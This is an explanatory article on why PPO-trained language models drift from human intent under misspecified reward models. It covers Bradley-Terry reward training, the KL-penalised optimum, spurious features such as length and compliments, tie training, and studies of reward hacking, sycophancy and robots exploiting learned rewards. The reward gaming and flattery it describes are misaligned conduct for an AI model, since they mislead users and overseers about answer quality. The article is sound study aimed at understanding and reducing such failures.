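# How a misspecified reward model and distribution shift lead PPO-trained language models away from human intent

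## Reward models, PPO and the gap between score and intent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as writing a helpful reply or a faithful summary, where most readers can say which of two answers they prefer but nobody can write a formula for a good one. Asking a person to judge every answer during training would be far too slow, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The classic version of RLHF uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make these adjustments.

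In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the score that PPO raises is only an estimate of what people want, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Where the estimate is wrong, training can raise the score without improving the answers, or while making them worse.

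The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The true reward is how well a response serves what people intend, which cannot be measured directly during training. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes instead, in this case the reward model's output.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using supervised learning on about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the model from which PPO later starts. A frozen copy of it also serves as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved during training.

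The researchers next collected preference data, which consisted of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person preferred. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which normally gives a probability for each possible next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

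The step from choices to scores rests on an assumption that statisticians have used since the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. It holds that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $r$ the score. Equal scores mean a predicted chance of 50%. A score difference of 1.1 means 75%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

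$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.29 to the loss before averaging if the reward model scores the preferred response 1.1 points higher than the other, and 1.39 if it scores the preferred response 1.1 points lower.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change the loss. More generally, comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

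The loss also carries no information about why a response was preferred. A reward model can lower it by rewarding any property that tends to accompany preferred responses, including spurious features, which predict preference in the data but do not themselves make a response better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a limitation of the method that current approaches often pick up correlates of human feedback and miss its causes.

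### What PPO maximises

Once the reward model exists, training needs prompts but no further labels. The roughly 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's PPO stage carried none. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes responses with higher scores more probable. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model behind:

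$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every response from the policy is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the divergence is about 3 nats.

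The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. *REBEL* (2024), which compares PPO with other algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts, uses a value of 0.05, so one extra point of reward offsets 20 nats. A response could therefore become almost half a billion times more probable before the penalty cancelled a one-point gain. Over a summary of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so small shifts in word choice add up to a large change in the distribution of whole responses.

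*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs from straying too far from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason implies that the score deserves less confidence for outputs unlike that data.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, before it was used on language models. When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action, and the reward model's score arrives only when the response is complete, so it is unclear which tokens deserve the credit. Another network, the value function, helps by predicting the eventual reward from the text so far. PPO compares this prediction with what follows, then makes tokens more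 probable if they led to more reward than predicted and less probable if they led to less. Both OpenAI teams started the value function from the reward model's parameters. The value function makes training less noisy, but it offers no independent check on the score because it learns to predict that same score.

PPO's other distinctive part is the clipped ratio. PPO updates the model several times on each batch of responses, and without a limit these updates can overshoot badly. It therefore divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and removes any benefit from moving this ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and led to more reward than predicted, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full. Schulman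 and colleagues tested this band on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. PPO samples on-policy, so each new batch comes from the current policy and resets the baseline for the ratio. Ten successive increases of a fifth would raise a token's probability from 10% to 62%. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference model.

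### Where score and intent come apart

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) groups the problems with RLHF into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Similarly, the proxy reward can diverge from human intent in three ways: labellers may choose responses that don't match what people intend, the reward model may fit the labels poorly, and it may be less accurate on new responses than on old ones.

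Labels differ from human intent even before a reward model is trained on them. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labellers had not written most of the prompts and could only guess from the text what the user wanted. Labellers were also told to prioritise helpfulness to the user while producing training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, since those were what the team really cared about. Stiennon and colleagues recount that an earlier summarisation project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. In their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions and stayed in constant contact with them. Labellers and researchers then agreed 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

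Better instructions cannot help a labeller who is unable to see the fault. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reviewing machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model trained on such labels learns what people approve of, which can include text that sounds right but is wrong.

Reward models also make errors because they fit their labels imperfectly. More labels from the same people would reduce these errors, but not those caused by labellers misreading what the user wants. For InstructGPT, two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had contributed to their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) gives 60 to 75% as the usual ceiling for accuracy on comparisons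 held back from training.

These percentages are hard to interpret because some of the labellers' choices are noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect reward model predicts only three in four choices correctly on pairs whose scores differ by 1.1. An accuracy of 72% could therefore come from an excellent reward model and inconsistent labellers, or from a reward model that makes the same mistake about every long answer. These two cases have very different consequences once PPO optimizes for high scores.

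Some of the misfit comes from having too few comparisons, and more data reduces it. Misspecification, where no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere, is harder to fix. The Bradley-Terry model can cause it because, as Liu and colleagues explain, its standard form assumes that all annotators share one underlying set of preferences. If half of them want brief answers and half want thorough ones, a single score per response cannot represent both groups, however many pairs they label.

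Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from supervised policies, and only some came from policies that had already undergone PPO. As training proceeds, the responses the reward model has to score become less like the ones it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not detect this shift, because those comparisons come from the same pool as the training data. Lambert and Calandra object that developers routinely take a rising score as a sign of a better model, although nobody has shown that the score keeps tracking quality for the current policy.

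*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that early PPO runs soon produced outputs full of empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, while the rewards rose and the KL divergence spiked. Any lawyer would have preferred a readable summary, but the preference data presumably contained few pairs that would have taught the reward model to do the same. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to a limited extent, but each round requires more human labour.

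### Names for the failure

Reward distortion is the gap between proxy reward and true reward on the policy's own responses. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward, it is

$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big]$$

Subtracting the true reward from the proxy reward only makes sense if both use the same scale and zero point. A natural choice is to set both to zero at the reference model's average. Suppose that after some training the proxy reward has risen by 2 points and the true reward by 0.8. The distortion is 1.2, but the policy is still better than the reference model. If further training raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.3, the distortion reaches 2 and the policy is getting worse. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises, so distortion can build up well before overoptimisation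 begins.

Because nobody can observe the true reward, experimenters often substitute a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the training pairs for proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In the earlier study they build on, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

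Most authors use the terms overoptimisation, reward hacking or Goodhart's law, and seldom reward distortion. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects it closely with reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues define as optimisation towards responses with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overoptimisation as a special case of reward hacking, while Aouad and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably and call overoptimisation an extreme form of Goodhart's law. The terms overlap, but they describe the same concern. The problem is also hard to prevent by design. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that, leaving trivial cases aside,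 a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

The word "distortion" has another, older meaning in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. There it measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose, at worst, because ballots record rankings but not how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a review of the concept's first 15 years, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the measure to RLHF. Distortion in this sense concerns combining different people's preferences, whereas reward distortion can arise even with a single labeller.

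An error in a learned reward model can be harder to find than a loophole in a programmed grader, such as a unit test that faulty code can pass. Someone wrote the grader's rules and can inspect them, but the reward model's error is in its fitted parameters and may stay hidden until a response scores higher than it should. Newer algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the value function with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt, depend on the quality of the reward just as PPO does.

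## How a reward model learns to reward the wrong features

The training loss doesn't account for people's reasons for a choice, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length whenever better answers in the preference data tend to be longer. This can happen even if the labellers never cared about length and made no mistakes.

Labellers sometimes favour a feature that makes a response no better, such as flattery, and a reward model that accurately predicts their preferences will reward it too. Correcting this requires different labels, whereas changes to training can help when the labels are good but the reward model learned the wrong features from them.

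### Why length can earn a reward

A small example shows how good prediction and misplaced reward go together. It uses least squares, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the quality $q$ of responses has a variance of 1. The reward model has no direct access to quality, only an imperfect reading of it, $m = q + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of everything else and also has a variance of 1. It also has the length $l$ of each response, scaled to a variance of 1, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The best estimate of the form $am + bl$ solves

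$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has the variances of the reading and the length on its diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal. The right-hand side contains the covariance of each with quality. The solution gives the estimate $0.43m + 0.29l$, which explains 57% of the variance of quality, compared with 50% for the reading alone.

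If all the quantities are normally distributed and labellers always choose the better response, the estimate that uses length also predicts the winner correctly more often than the reading alone, in 77.3% of new pairs compared with 75%. A developer who selects reward models by held-out accuracy will therefore select the one that rewards length.

But adding length to a response doesn't improve it. Making a response longer by one standard deviation still raises its score by 0.29, as much as improving its quality by two-thirds of a standard deviation would. On new responses whose length is unrelated to quality, the reward model's accuracy falls to 72.1%, below that of the reading alone. If longer responses tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality, accuracy falls to 66.7%. A policy that pads its answers shifts the data in this direction because it adds length without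 quality.

More labels of the same kind would not help. The weights 0.43 and 0.29 come from the true variances and covariances, so the reward model would learn them even from unlimited data. It gives weight to length because its reading of quality is noisy. If the noise variance were 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on length would be 0.06, and with no noise it would be zero.

### Misleading patterns in text

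In the regression example, the correlation occurs naturally in correctly labelled data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identify two other causes of the same problem in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, namely annotation errors and kinds of text missing from the annotated data. They trained small text generators with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, but argue that the choice of algorithm does not affect whether bad text can receive a high reward.

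One study of annotation errors turned Sudoku into a text-generation task to get full control over the labels. The generator received the opening cells of a grid as a sequence of digits and had to write the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier's training data contained a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labeled "valid". Those 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

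The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, yet it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of generated grids ending in 7 rose to around 85%. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a generator that had only imitated the grids labelled valid. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the held-out grids had the same labelling error, so accepting an invalid grid ending in 7 counted as correct.

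Pang and colleagues' example of a naturally occurring correlation comes from Chinese-to-English translation. Using translations in which experts had marked the errors, they trained a scorer to predict whether each token belonged to an error-free stretch. The experts had treated 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. This may have been fair, since an ellipsis in a good translation does little harm. But the scorer gave ellipses a near-maximum reward wherever they appeared, and by the end of training more than three-quarters of the sampled translations contained one.

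Overall quality did not improve. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, the starting model scored 23.1 and no model trained on the learned reward exceeded 21.0. In another training run, the model favoured the word "conduct", which the experts had marked as error-free about 95% of the time. In one of its translations, countries "conduct the evidence" of a virus. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only shift the problem to less obvious patterns.

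The remaining case is distribution shift, here called covariate shift, in which the reward model's training data lacks the kind of output the policy learns to produce. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to write summaries faithful to every article in a group, using a faithfulness classifier as the reward. The classifier was 79% accurate on held-out data, but the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer. A nearly empty summary is technically faithful because it contradicts nothing, but the classifier's training data had no examples that short to show whether they were acceptable.

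In another Sudoku experiment, all of the classifier's training grids ended in 1. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that also ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits. Preference data likewise do not determine how to score responses unlike those in the data, so reward models that agree on familiar responses may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### Accurate reward models that produced failing robots

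Simulated robots offer cleaner evidence, because researchers can write down the true reward and compare the learned one with it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a robot arm reaching for a target and robots feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, trained a small neural network on the pairs, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's score. For this last step, they used PPO for feeding and scratching and another algorithm for reaching. For comparison, they also trained robots directly on the true reward.

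| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing robot than to the successful one, so poor optimisation cannot explain these failures. In the reaching task, the failing robot scored 45.0 on average and the successful one scored 3.4.

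The feeding robot shows how a reward model can reward a relevant feature in the wrong way. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth. In most of the training data the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, shrank as the spoon came closer. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. Moving the spoon behind the patient's head therefore received a higher reward than feeding the patient.

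In the reaching task, the problem came from the arm's joint angles and angular velocities, which the reward model received as inputs even though they played no part in the true reward. Tien and colleagues call these distractor features. Fast movement happened to accompany high reward slightly more often than slow movement did, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. The trained arm folded itself up and spun at speeds far above those in the training data, where even a small weight produced a large score.

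Removing the distractors greatly improved the robot's performance on the reaching task, which fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in the input. Removing them did not clearly help on the feeding task, because the main problem there was the distance feature.

A further experiment resembles the noisy reading in the regression example. When the feeding task's reward model had all the relevant information, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the reward model had no information about where the food was, the robot succeeded 4.0% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the remaining relevant features and some on irrelevant joint angles. A robot without information about the food's location still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered for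 learning the reward even though a robot could do the task without it.

More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better robot behaviour either. In experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. Tien and colleagues chose tasks where they had already found the failure, and used small networks with hand-chosen inputs, so their results show how an accurate reward model can fail, but not how often large language reward models do.

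### When more data cannot remove the error

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such errors can persist even with unlimited data. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the same kind of logistic loss as reward-model training. Its equations also apply to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features.

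Take one feature that determines quality, such as factual accuracy, and one spurious feature, such as length. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which preferred responses exceed rejected ones in accuracy and in length. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ be the average squared difference in accuracy, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the differences in accuracy and length. As long as differences in score stay small, the weight that training gives to length is proportional to

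$$\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c$$

The first term reflects what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, the tendency of preferred responses to be longer on average. The second reflects correlation leakage, where differences in length correlate with differences in accuracy. Leakage can make the reward model give weight to length even if preferred responses aren't longer than rejected ones on average. Both terms depend on the data source, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't change them.

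Under the theorem, either condition "generically" produces a nonzero weight, but there is an important exception. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on accuracy, and that accuracy is measured exactly. Then $\mu_s/\mu_c$ equals $\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc}$, the two terms cancel, and length gets no weight. Length also got no weight in the regression example when quality was measured without noise. So a correlation between length and quality misleads a reward model only if the model measures quality imperfectly or the labels depart from the assumed form. Both conditions are likely in practice, since no reward model can measure factual accuracy directly from a text and labellers' preferences vary.

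Moya and colleagues explain that a spurious weight does no harm while the correlation holds. But if the correlation changes for the worse, part of the resulting error remains no matter how much data from before the change the model was trained on.

The researchers tested this on a neural network with a setup close to the regression example. Each item had a hidden quality that determined the preferences. The network received noisy features caused by quality and spurious features correlated with it, all mixed together by a fixed random function. One spurious input had a noise setting of 0.15, against 1.0 for the causal features, so the shortcut was easy to exploit. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

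They then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels based on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant, but in the training data they had a 0.99 correlation with the true value. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% of pairs without it, and 64% of pairs with it reversed.

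### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues add ties to the preference data to weaken the influence of spurious features. A tie is a pair of responses that are equal in quality but differ in their spurious features, and a random draw decides which one is labelled "preferred". Because the label is random, scoring either response higher raises the average loss. If a model scores both responses equally, its average loss on the tie is 0.69. If it scores one of them 1.1 points higher, the average rises to 0.84, because a wrong prediction adds more to the loss than a right one removes. Training therefore pushes the two scores together, and since the responses differ only in spurious features, it does this by reducing the weight on those features.

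In the regression example, suppose developers add one tie for every three ordinary pairs. The two responses in each tie have the same reading of quality, and the difference in their lengths has five times the usual variance. The weight on length then falls from 0.29 to 0.10, while the weight on the reading rises from 0.43 to 0.48. Accuracy on the original kind of pair falls from 77.3% to 76.3%, because length carried some information there. If the correlation reverses, accuracy is 73.0%, compared with 66.7% without the ties.

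The neural network benefited in a similar way. With ties making up a quarter of its training data, its accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%. The hotel experiment compared two sorts of tie, as the researchers explain in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong:

| Training data for the hotel model | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
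|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties had more training data in total, which could account for part of the gain. But the two sets of ties were the same size, and the ties with greater differences helped much more when the correlation reversed, so the content of the ties must have mattered.

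*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines which ties are worth adding. If the model scores both responses equally, training on the tie changes nothing. The further apart the two scores are, the more training on the tie changes the model, up to a limit. The paper therefore proposes choosing the ties with the largest score gaps, which doesn't require a list of spurious features. In its experiments, this method reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

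Developers can instead collect pairs in which the better response has less of a spurious feature, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. According to the LessWrong post, each such pair reduces the weight on the feature more than a tie does, but developers must know which feature to target. Varied ties can also reduce the weight on features nobody has identified, as long as the two responses happen to differ in them.

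So far, the evidence for ties comes from artificial data, one small language model and DPO. Moya and colleagues call testing on natural preference data an important next step, and they have no automatic way to construct ties. They also did not use PPO to optimise against a reward model trained on ties, which would be a much harder test than a fixed set of hotel pairs. The later discussion of corrections covers other ways to remove bias, including changes to the reward model itself.

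### When the labels contain the bias

Tie training assumes that people would make the same choice if only a spurious feature changed. Researchers can test this assumption to tell errors of generalisation from biases in the labels. They take two responses, alter only the length or tone of one, and have both the labellers and the reward model rank the pair again. If only the reward model's ranking changes, it has generalised badly, but if the labellers' ranking changes too, the model has learned their bias.

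*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the reward-model half of this test and reports that reward models reversed their preferences after edits meant to preserve the responses' meaning. In one example, the question was when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, and the better answer was 2 August 1776. The reward model switched its preference to 4 July after the researchers added a warning to the better answer that it might be misleading and a note to the other that it was helpful and safe.

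Such a warning isn't entirely neutral, since it might also make a person trust the answer less. The paper's paraphrasing test avoids this problem. In that test, another language model replaced words with synonyms until the preference reversed. Because the procedure searched for reversals, it shows that they exist but not how often ordinary rewording causes them. The researchers attribute the reversals to features that predict preference in the training data but stop predicting it after small changes.

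Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, comes at least partly from the human preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. This alone does not prove a bias, because users are often right and the responses that agreed with them may also have been correct. But when the researchers compared convincingly written sycophantic answers with correct ones, both people and preference models (the paper's term for reward models) chose the sycophantic answer in a non-negligible share of cases.

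A reward model that reproduces these choices fits its labels well, and its held-out accuracy rises because of the bias. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists sycophancy, verbosity and an agreeable tone as shortcuts that reward models exploit. A shortcut can originate with the reward model or with the labellers. Labellers may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, in which case the reward model has learned to reward a correlate of quality rather than quality itself. If labellers prefer the longer of two equally informative answers, the reward model has learned their bias.

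Training on ties can only partly correct for biased labels, because someone has to judge that two responses are equally good. A labeller who likes flattery may rate a flattering answer and a more accurate plain one as equal, and training on that tie would teach the reward model to value them equally. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its authors agree that tie training cannot make a model's judgements better than the best judgement available. Ties can still help if careful reviewers with more time or better information choose them. The reward model would then rely less on features that impress hurried labellers, but it would keep any bias those reviewers share.

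## How PPO amplifies a rewarded feature

PPO adjusts the policy using only the scores, with no information about which features of a response produced them. If the reward model has learned to reward a spurious feature, PPO therefore makes that feature more common in the policy's responses, just as it would a real improvement.

### A single update

Once the reward model has scored a batch of responses, PPO compares the outcome after each token with the value function's prediction. The difference is the advantage, and Schulman and colleagues use it to set the direction in which the policy's parameters $\theta$ should change:

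$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text generated before that token, and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the token more probable, and a negative advantage reverses that direction.

Suppose the policy opens 20% of its answers to some prompt with a compliment to the user. Answers with the compliment score 1.4 on average, and the others score 1.0. An accurate value function predicts 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.08 before the first token and 1.4 after the compliment. The compliment therefore has an average advantage of 0.32 and a plain opening has an average advantage of −0.08, so the update makes compliments more common.

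If $p$ is the share of answers with a compliment, the expected score is $1.0 + 0.4p$. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of a compliment is $0.4\,p(1-p)$, or 0.064 when $p$ is 20%. This slope equals the covariance between the score and the presence of a compliment.

The PPO update doesn't depend on the source of the 0.4-point difference. The reward model may reward compliments directly, or the answers that open with one may happen to be more accurate. If accuracy explains the difference, the pressure to open with a compliment fades once the policy learns to write equally accurate answers without one, because the scores no longer differ. If the compliment itself earns the reward, both the difference and the pressure persist.

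The KL penalty does not affect the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. The penalty's effect grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the balance between reward and penalty determines where the policy would end up if training ran to convergence.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

That end point has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the expected reward of any policy $q$ minus the KL penalty is

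$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

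In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, but the result is much older. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

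The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A biased reward therefore biases the policy, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight.

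### How features change as the penalty weakens

Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, and $\pi_\lambda$ for the optimal policy at that value. When $\lambda$ is zero the policy is the reference model, and as $\lambda$ rises the reward counts for more. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$$

Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the current average. PPO uses a similar rule, with the value function providing the average.

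Now let $f$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length or whether it contains a compliment. Multiplying the relative change in each response's probability by the probability itself and by $f(y)$, then summing over responses, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(f, r)$$

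A feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the policy's own responses. A feature with positive covariance becomes more common, whether it causes the reward or merely accompanies it, while the average of a feature with zero covariance does not change.

The identity also applies when $f$ is itself a reward. If $f$ is the proxy reward, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the average proxy reward never falls as $\lambda$ rises. If $f$ is the true reward, its average rises while responses the proxy scores higher tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. Overoptimisation along this path therefore begins where the covariance between proxy and true reward turns negative.

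Reward distortion changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward model's error and its score. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the covariance equals the variance of the errors, so distortion grows whenever the errors vary.

The formula holds for each prompt separately, so the relevant covariance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A correlation computed across all prompts could be misleading, because easy prompts may receive both better answers and higher scores.

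### From 2% of responses to 75%

A phrase such as "I hope this helps" might occur in 2% of the reference model's responses. In this example, the phrase is independent of everything else the reward model scores, and it adds 0.5 to the reward without making the response any better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that a person chooses the response with the phrase, all else being equal.

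With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of every response containing the phrase by an extra factor of $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148. The phrase is independent of the other scored features, so their effects cancel in a comparison of responses with and without it. The odds of the phrase therefore rise from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020, to about 3.03, which means it appears in roughly 75% of responses.

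| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Share of responses with the phrase at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

The share of responses with the rewarded feature, $p$, rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The feature's covariance with the reward is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, which is about 13 times as large when the share is 50% as when it is 2%. Halving the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 adds two percentage points to the share, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 55.

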